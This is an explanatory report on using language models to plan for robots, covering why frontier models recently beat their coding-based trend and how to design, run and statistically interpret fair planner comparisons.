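Language models that are better at coding also tend to do better on robot benchmarks, which suggests that general progress helps with robots and that missing physical data does not fully explain the failures. In November 2026, Playground compared 21 language models using its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines many robot benchmarks into one rating. It averaged each model's standing on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81 with the robot rating, where 1 would mean the same order in both. The link is plausible because these models often control robots by writing code.

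The newest leading models don't fit the pattern. Playground drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October and measured how far above it later models scored. On its scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of outscoring another model on the same benchmark.

| Model | Points above the coding trend | Points above when general intelligence is also taken into account |
|---|---|---|
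| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (rated on one robot benchmark) | 237 | 198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has about nine times the odds that its coding scores would predict, and Fable 5.2 has about three times. Earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line, so Fable 5.2's lead is much less striking than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

A curved trend could produce the same pattern, if robot skill rises faster than coding skill near the top. Gemini 4 Carbon makes that less likely, because its coding percentile is 84, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's 86, but its robot rating is close to the line. From the previous Gemini to Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70, while from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra they rose by 7 and 317.

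This gap is the main evidence for Playground's suspicion that AI companies now train their models for robots, though Playground also says its public results can't identify the cause. The gain could come from better vision, which coding tests barely measure, or from practice in other spatial work, such as 3D design software. Greater persistence in long tasks would also help, since a model that keeps correcting itself finishes more attempts. The timing suggests a cause related to fine control, because Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and then the leading model's odds on them rose 21-fold in three months.

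### What the companies disclose

The companies that build these models publish little about their physical-world training data. The fullest statement is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which lists the Gemini 3.5 training data plus "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks". It does not give the datasets' sizes or specify whether they include robot video, simulation or human labels.

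Anthropic has made the clearest statement against this explanation. Berman and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that "a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training" could, on a good run, pick up a plate and set it on a stove. Their overall score for physical tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. If none of the Claude models in that comparison had robotics training, the score more than tripled without it.

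They also found a likely reason, which is that newer models learn more from feedback within a task. In simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, older and newer models did about equally well on the first try, except for Mythos Preview on the pendulum. The newer models improved much more on later tries, when they had the results of earlier ones. Learning from feedback within a task is a general ability that helps with debugging software as well as moving a robot arm. The result fits the gains from extra steps on RoboDojo.

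Other researchers share this interpretation. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) argues that frontier models get their abilities from training at a scale that would be costly to match with robot data alone, while VLAs can generalize only as far as the collected robot data allows.

A model with "no robotics training" may still have learned from physical-world data, because text on the web includes robotics papers, simulator code and documentation for common robot arms. To address this problem, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game that no model could have seen before. Every model played it poorly under direct control. Their statement about robotics training predates Claude Fable 5.2 by four months, so it doesn't conflict with Playground's suspicion. Anthropic's models could have improved for years through general ability alone and then received robot training in the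 autumn.

### An experiment that would decide

The studies that changed a model's training all lack a matched control. The missing experiment would take one open VLM and make four versions of it, three of them with the same amount of extra training:

- robot camera images with depth, attempted grasps and what happened next;
- the same images with only the names of the objects;
- code and other general material;
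- no extra training.

Each version would then plan for the same robots in the same harness, with the same low-level policy. The objects and at least one of the robots would be absent from all of the training. Half of the attempts would use only ordinary pictures, and half would also include exact object positions. Detecting a difference of 10 points around a 50% success rate takes about 400 attempts per version in each condition, or 3,200 in total, about 1.5 times the 2,100 that GPT-6 Astra made on RoboDojo.

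If the version trained with depth and results clearly beat the other three, the data hypothesis would hold for that model. If the version trained with only object names did equally well, the models' main problem would have been unfamiliarity with a robot's cameras. A tie with the version trained on code would favour general capability as the explanation. If the lead appeared when the models were given ordinary pictures but disappeared when they were given exact positions, the physical data would have taught the model where things are but little about how to handle them.

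The result for a 27-billion-parameter model might not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, and only OpenAI could run the same test on that model. Outside researchers could run a weaker test by comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on a robot with an unusual gripper and oddly placed cameras. Robot-specific training should help most with the arms, grippers and camera positions that are common in public datasets, so this robot would reduce its advantage. If GPT-6.2 Astra's lead shrank sharply, Playground's explanation would look much more likely. If the lead stayed the same, the gain would probably come from something more general.

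## How to design and read a comparison

The experiment with four versions of one model would change only the training. Few studies so far isolate a single change that well, and how to read a study's scores depends on what it held fixed. The table compares eight of these studies. The column on help lists what the model received beyond camera images and a plain instruction.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Help for the model | Baseline | Attempts |
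|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot, Shi and colleagues | Source of the commands | Robots, jobs, low-level policy | Task advice, list of common commands | Expert human; low-level policy alone | 20 per job and method |
| Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues | Model | Robot, tools, starting position | Map and path-planning software | Three people with the same tools | 30 per model |
| *Claude plays robotics*, Berman and colleagues | Model; level of control | Prompt template, simulator | Force readings; a VLA's proposals in some tests | The VLA alone | 200 per model on familiar tasks, 36 on new ones |
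| *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu and colleagues | One part of the system at a time | Every other part | Scene description based on simulator data | VLA alone; simple two-level system | 1,000 per setting and task type |
| RoboDojo, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | Model | Harness, tasks | Task recipe | 40 public policies, without the recipe | 2,100 for GPT-6 Astra |
| RoboMME, Jedlicki and colleagues | Model; frame rate and prompt | Test scenes, list of skills | Simulator carries out each skill | Human players with similar controls | 800 per set-up |
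| RoboColiseum, Huang and colleagues | Model | Harness, scenes, random seed | Noisy depth, gripper dimensions | Public robot policies | One per case |
| *JustRUA* | One part of the harness at a time | GPT-6 Astra, layouts | Task recipe; depth and code in later versions | Official RoboDojo harness | 111 per version |

The headline scores can't be compared directly because their baselines differ so much. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48% on RoboDojo, higher than every public robot policy, while the best model on Butter-Bench scored 40%, less than half of what people achieved with the same tools.

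Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time, returning to the same standard system before each change. JustRUA also changed one part at a time, but kept each change that helped and tested the next one on top of it. An engineer would build a system this way, but it makes the order of the changes matter. For example, JustRUA rejected named skills before adding depth, so it is unknown whether named skills would help a model that has depth.

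### Separating planner error from executor error

A score for the whole robot mixes two kinds of error. The planner can choose the wrong command, and the executor can fail to carry out a correct one. The executor turns the command into movement and can be a low-level policy, a scripted routine or a person with a remote control.

Suppose a job takes five steps. At each step, the planner gives the correct command 95% of the time, and the executor carries out a correct command 90% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the whole job succeeds with probability 0.855⁵, or about 46%.

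| System | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real planner, real executor | 85.5% | 46% |
| Perfect planner, real executor | 90% | 59% |
| Real planner, perfect executor | 95% | 77% |

A perfect planner would add 13 points and a perfect executor 31, so the executor is the better place to spend effort. The two gains total 44 points, less than the 54 the real system loses, because some attempts contain both kinds of error and fixing only one kind doesn't make them succeed.

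This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never recovers from one. Real robots often break both assumptions. If one badly placed lamp caused every failure, the failures would fall on the same attempts, and the job could succeed as much as 85.5% of the time with the same error rate per step. Recovery changes the success rates even more. If the robot noticed every failed step and retried it once, the three rates would be about 90%, 95% and 99%. The executor would fail as often on each try as before, but replacing it would now add only 9 points, and a test would need far more attempts to detect the difference.

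Running all three versions checks the assumptions. If they hold, the real system's success rate equals the product of the other two rates (0.59 × 0.77 ≈ 0.45). If the real rate is much higher, planner and executor errors tend to occur in the same attempts. A much lower rate suggests that the two parts work poorly together, for instance because the planner uses words that the low-level policy can't interpret.

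**A human or perfect planner.** Judging by the expert human's score in Hi Robot, planning accounted for about 25 of the 36 points of progress that GPT-4o lost, and execution for the other 11. Human experts are not perfect planners, though, since π0.5's own planning later outscored one. The person and the model also need to attempt the same tasks. Chen and colleagues tested their steerable policy with a human planner on one set of tasks and with model planners on another, so the difference between those scores would not measure the model's planning error.

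Simulators make it easy to swap in a perfect executor, but the new executor can introduce its own problems. In the RoboMME tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 77.8% of attempts when the simulator carried out the model's chosen skills, and in 92.1% when the model chose every gripper position itself. The perfect executor should have made the job easier, but the set-up with skills gave the model far fewer frames and no wrist-camera view. In one task, the prompt also said that the gripper would reopen after pressing a button, but the button skill left it closed, so the model kept pressing. It succeeded in 28% of attempts at that task, and in all of them once Jedlicki and colleagues corrected the prompt.

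A perfect executor also carries out the planner's mistaken commands exactly. In *PartInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of fine manipulation, every system that used a VLM as its planner did worse when a perfect motion planner replaced the learned policy. The learned policy had followed each instruction for only a few steps before the VLM chose again, which presumably limited the damage from mistaken instructions.

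**Commands scored offline.** The third method leaves out the executor. MemER used it to score planners against recordings. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, includes an offline test with 145 scenes and 562 annotated frames. The test separately scores how well a planner breaks a job into steps, judges whether a step is finished, tracks the state of the scene, and decides when to move on. *VLA-OS* (2025) used an intermediate method. It divided long simulated tasks into subtasks by hand, reset the simulator to the start of each one, and separately scored whether the plan was right at that point and whether the executor could carry out a correct plan.

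Offline tests are easy to run and repeat, but they rarely include situations that the planner's own mistakes would create. A planner might choose good actions in every recorded scene and still choose badly after putting the lid on an empty box. A good offline score is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner recovers from its mistakes.

The executor may also ignore the planner, a source of error that neither swap isolates. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports that the positions chosen by its VLM had almost no influence on the robot's movements, because the image and the instruction outweighed them. In such a system a better planner changes nothing, and a reader might wrongly conclude that planning doesn't matter. A simple test is to send deliberately wrong commands. If the success rate stays the same, the executor wasn't following the planner.

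All of this is easier if the system logs every decision. LADDER attributes a lost step to the planner when one of the planner's decisions made the loss final. Two of the systems tested had no such log, so LADDER could only classify their failures by what happened to the object.

### Fair conditions

Two planners in a comparison should receive the same images, the same list of commands, the same record of earlier steps and the same limits on time and movement. Qin and colleagues describe a benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra had 3,000 steps when it controlled the robot alone. When it could also call a trained policy, the developers scored each run at both 3,000 and 5,000 steps. Only the 3,000-step scores are comparable, because the extra steps could explain the difference at 5,000. In 31 of the 510 attempts, the demonstration supplied with the task also showed the test scene itself.

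*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* has a neater way to compare time limits. The team ran each RoboDojo attempt to the standard limit, recorded the score, and let unfinished attempts continue to ten times that limit. Both scores come from the same attempts, so differences in luck or starting layout can't explain the gap. It is also easy to check whether a limit matters at all. In LADDER, successful attempts by systems with learned policies took less than half the allowed time on average. In failed attempts, the policy often spent most of the time moving aimlessly, so a longer limit probably wouldn't have rescued many of them.

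Effort spent on the prompt is harder to equalize because papers rarely measure it. Jedlicki and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. In an early full run, GPT-6 Astra failed all 50 attempts at a task that involved swinging a cube left and right. The front camera faces the robot, so left and right are reversed in its image, and the instruction didn't specify whose left and right to use. The team added a sentence about this to the prompt, and in the final run the model succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. Those 49 successes added 6 points to its overall score of 92.1%. Without them, it would have scored below the human 90.5%.

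The sentence was reasonable, and a person would want the same clarification. But the team found the problem in the test-scene results, and nobody did the same for another model in that harness. It would be fairer to set aside some scenes for adjusting prompts, give every model the same number of rounds of adjustment, and then run the test scenes once. Jedlicki and colleagues did part of this for their skill-based tests. They first tried two of the corrections on separate scenes, and they gave GPT-4o every correction they had made for GPT-6 Astra.

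A well-meant hint can give away the answer. In one task, the robot has to press a button at the moment a moving cube reaches a target. Jedlicki and colleagues added a note that pressing takes about 1.5 seconds, and GPT-6 Astra's successes rose from 24 to 43 out of 50, partly because it also received more frequent frames. But the simulator's waiting skill always stopped 1.5 seconds before the right moment, so the model could succeed by pressing as soon as waiting stopped working. They reported that result separately and did not treat it as evidence that the model could judge timing by sight.

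A trained planner has a different advantage when the test scenes resemble its training data, as they did in Hi Robot. The comparison is still useful to someone who has that robot and that job, but it doesn't show how well either planner would work in another kitchen. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a real-robot benchmark distinct from the similarly named RoboColiseum, handles this with an Open Track for systems with no task-specific training and a Fine-tune Track for systems with a controlled amount. A study of a single robot could do much the same by testing the trained planner twice, on familiar scenes and on scenes with new objects.

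General models also change without notice. Jedlicki and colleagues could specify the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI offers no dated versions of GPT-6 Astra, so they could only give the date they used it, October 11, 2026. Updates to the software around the model can also change scores, so JustRUA's team fixed the version of the coding agent that ran its tests.

Finally, a simulator that pauses while the model computes hides the model's delay. Hu and colleagues list this as a limit of their study, which assumed that delay was unimportant and used scenes where nothing moved by itself. Each attempt had a two-minute limit, and the standard system called the planner every eight seconds, or about 15 times. At the 18 seconds per call that GPT-6 Astra averaged in the RoboMME tests, those calls alone would take four and a half minutes. A paused test is fine for measuring judgement, but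 a claim about a working robot requires running the same attempts again without pausing the simulator.

### How many attempts

Suppose one planner succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and another in 10 of 20. The scores are 70% and 50%, which looks like a clear win. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its robot results. With *n* attempts, a success rate of *p* and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the 95% interval are

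(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 of 20, this gives about 48% to 85%, and for 10 of 20 it gives 30% to 70%. These intervals overlap by more than 20 points, but overlap alone doesn't prove that there is no difference, so it's better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Here that runs from roughly −10 to +50 points, so the second planner could still be the better one.

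Ten attempts leave much more uncertainty, since seven successes are consistent with any true rate from 40% to 89%. Perfect scores and zeros are uncertain too. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the true rate could still be as low as 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 attempts. When there are no successes, the formula gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). A policy that failed all 36 attempts, as MolmoAct alone could have done on Anthropic's new tasks, might still have a true success rate of nearly 10%.

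According to the same survey, a team needs about 356 independent attempts per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At five minutes each, including resetting the scene, the 712 attempts would take 59 hours. This is why most real-robot studies can detect only large effects. A 5-point gain measured over 20 real-robot attempts is not enough evidence of an improvement.

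The attempts also have to be independent. Ten runs from the same starting position, or ten episodes that all use notes from one practice session, provide less information than ten independent attempts. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 100 attempts provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

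Testing many changes at once makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. The best of a dozen harness versions will usually look better than it is, so a team should rerun it on fresh scenes before reporting its score.

It also helps to run more attempts on the tasks with the noisiest scores. JustRUA ran its basic version eight times and found that most of the variation came from tasks where a near miss earned at most 50 points out of 100, so one slip could halve a task's score. With extra layouts for those tasks, 111 attempts gave a steadier overall score than 126 spread evenly over all the tasks.

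Teams can save attempts by checking results as they come in, but only with a test designed for it. Anyone who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every attempt and stops when it looks favourable will report differences that don't exist. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a test that allows repeated checking and stops early when one policy is clearly better, but runs longer when the policies are close. According to *Physical AI*, a sequential test like this can cut the number of attempts by up to 32% with the same error rates. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to richer measures, which would include progress scores.

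### Scenes, evaluators and partial credit

Toyota Research Institute's advice on robot evaluation starts with the test scenes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two shirt-folding policies, with five runs per policy from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the positions, and both mostly failed from another. If one policy had been given more of the easy positions, the study would have found a large but false difference between them.

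Repeating the same positions later also revealed the effect of a change in the room. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the positions, but after somebody reorganized the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same four. A team that ran its old planner in March and its new one in June could easily misjudge its progress because of such a change. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend marking the positions of objects or matching them to an overlaid photograph, and alternating between policies within one session.

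Matched scenes also allow a stronger statistical test. It uses only the scenes where one planner succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't distinguish them. If the planners were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of those scenes. Take the planners with 14 and 10 successes again, and suppose they attempted the same 20 scenes. In the most favourable case, the first succeeds on every scene the second does, plus four more. By chance, all four would favour the same planner 12.5% of the time, so the result still falls short of the usual 5% standard. Reaching it would take six differing scenes, all favouring the same planner (3.1%).

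Paired comparison is very sensitive when there are more scenes. On the 300 RoboMME attempts that Jedlicki and colleagues reran with more frames and a corrected prompt, GPT-6 Astra gained 119 successes and lost 3, which chance could not plausibly explain. GPT-4o gained 26 and lost 17, which could be due to chance. Pairing applies only to systems that ran on the same scenes. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* gives an average progress score of 62.60 for GPT-6 Astra supervising a VLA and 37.81 for the model alone, on identical scenes and seeds. The same table lists published scores for other policies as references, which are not paired results.

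Evaluators can also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of their team members watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them judged the attempt a failure and one a success. The paper advises having the task's designer write a detailed definition of success beforehand and someone else do the scoring. The evaluator shouldn't know which policy is running, as in Hi Robot's evaluation.

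A simulator's automatic check removes the evaluator's bias but can have odd criteria. In one group of RoboMME tasks, the robot must push a cube onto a target in the way a video shows, and the simulator counts success only if the gripper is open at the end. GPT-6 Astra declared the task complete with the gripper closed in 23 attempts, more than a third of its failures across all 800. Someone who only wanted the cube moved might well count some of those attempts as successes.

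Learned judges, usually VLMs that watch the recording, aren't yet accurate enough to replace people. *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 13 such judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on real successes and on real failures. If a judge is right 77% of the time on both, planners with true success rates of 70% and 50% would appear to succeed 61% and 50% of the time, so nearly half of the difference would disappear. The judge's mistakes may also favour one system's style of movement, which would bias the comparison.

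Software can do some checks by applying simple rules to the log. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest writing these rules as logical formulas, such as one that requires the gripper to stay above a certain height whenever it touches a bowl. A useful rule for a planner would forbid "pick up" commands while the gripper is full. With this rule, software would have counted one of GPT-4o's typical mistakes in Hi Robot.

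**Success and progress.** A success rate has a clear meaning but discards a lot of information. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake-flipping policy that succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but usually failed to lift it onto the plate. The success rate alone makes the policy look worthless, while the list of completed steps shows an engineer which movement to fix.

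Progress scores can mislead in the other direction, because they give partial credit for unfinished tasks. On RoboDojo's long tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a progress score of 21.45 but a success rate of 8.25%.

Chen and colleagues took away partial credit when the robot undid a step, for example by removing an object it had put in the right place, but always kept the credit for first touching or picking up an object. A robot that picked up every object but placed none correctly would therefore still score above zero. A comparison should report both the success rate and the partial-credit score, and explain how credit is given and taken away. Because a half-cleared table is seldom worth half the price of a fully cleared one, a buyer should usually look at the success rate first.

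### What a result supports

A comparison that changes only the model supports a claim about models, but only in that harness. The harness can't explain GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo. DeepSeek-Flash, using the same controls, also succeeded in only 1.92% of attempts there. A harness could still suit one model better than another, and the ranking of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra did reverse between two robot benchmarks with different harnesses.

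A comparison that changes only the harness supports a claim about the harness with that model. JustRUA's changes helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal, but it is an open question whether they would help a weaker model as much, since more frames help only a model that can use them. The RoboMME tests give reason for caution, because the corrections there raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 35.7 points more than GPT-4o's (95% interval 29.0 to 42.3).

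When both the model and the type of action it outputs change, the result compares whole systems. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.1% on RoboMME, 31 points above the best entry on the public leaderboard. That entry is a smaller model that was trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and outputs joint angles, while GPT-6 Astra outputs gripper positions and leaves the joints to a motion planner. Someone choosing a system for these tasks can use the 31-point gap directly, but it doesn't measure how much better GPT-6 Astra is at planning or remembering.

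A comparison should report cost alongside the score. JustRUA's best version cost at least $12.53 per attempt, while the version that only kept the full history cost $3.76. Li, Luo and colleagues list five things that studies rarely report: cost, how much scores vary between runs, whether the system being tested can see or query its judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how well simulated success predicts real success.

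A failure also supports a narrower conclusion than a success. One successful attempt at unscrewing a bottle cap would prove that the model can do it, while repeated failures prove only that it couldn't in that harness, with those cameras and that much time. Many of the limits reported for GPT-6 Astra, including its low scores on precision tasks and on video memory, turned out to be partly due to the set-up.

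Scores also become outdated quickly because new models replace old ones and harnesses improve even when the model stays the same, as JustRUA's did within two months of the first RoboDojo results. Hi Robot's comparison is still good evidence that a small planner trained for its job could beat GPT-4o in February 2025, but it doesn't show how current frontier models would compare.

Findings about method, such as the value of reporting how far a movement missed its target, probably last longer, but they too come from particular models. Hu and colleagues' result on planner size, for example, comes from tests of 2025 models on tabletop tasks.

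A team helps later readers most by making its comparison easy to repeat. Jedlicki and colleagues published their code, prompts and the outcome of every attempt, so another team can run a new model on the same 800 scenes and see exactly which outcomes changed. Without the scenes and prompts, a later team can only compare its score with an old percentage and can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.
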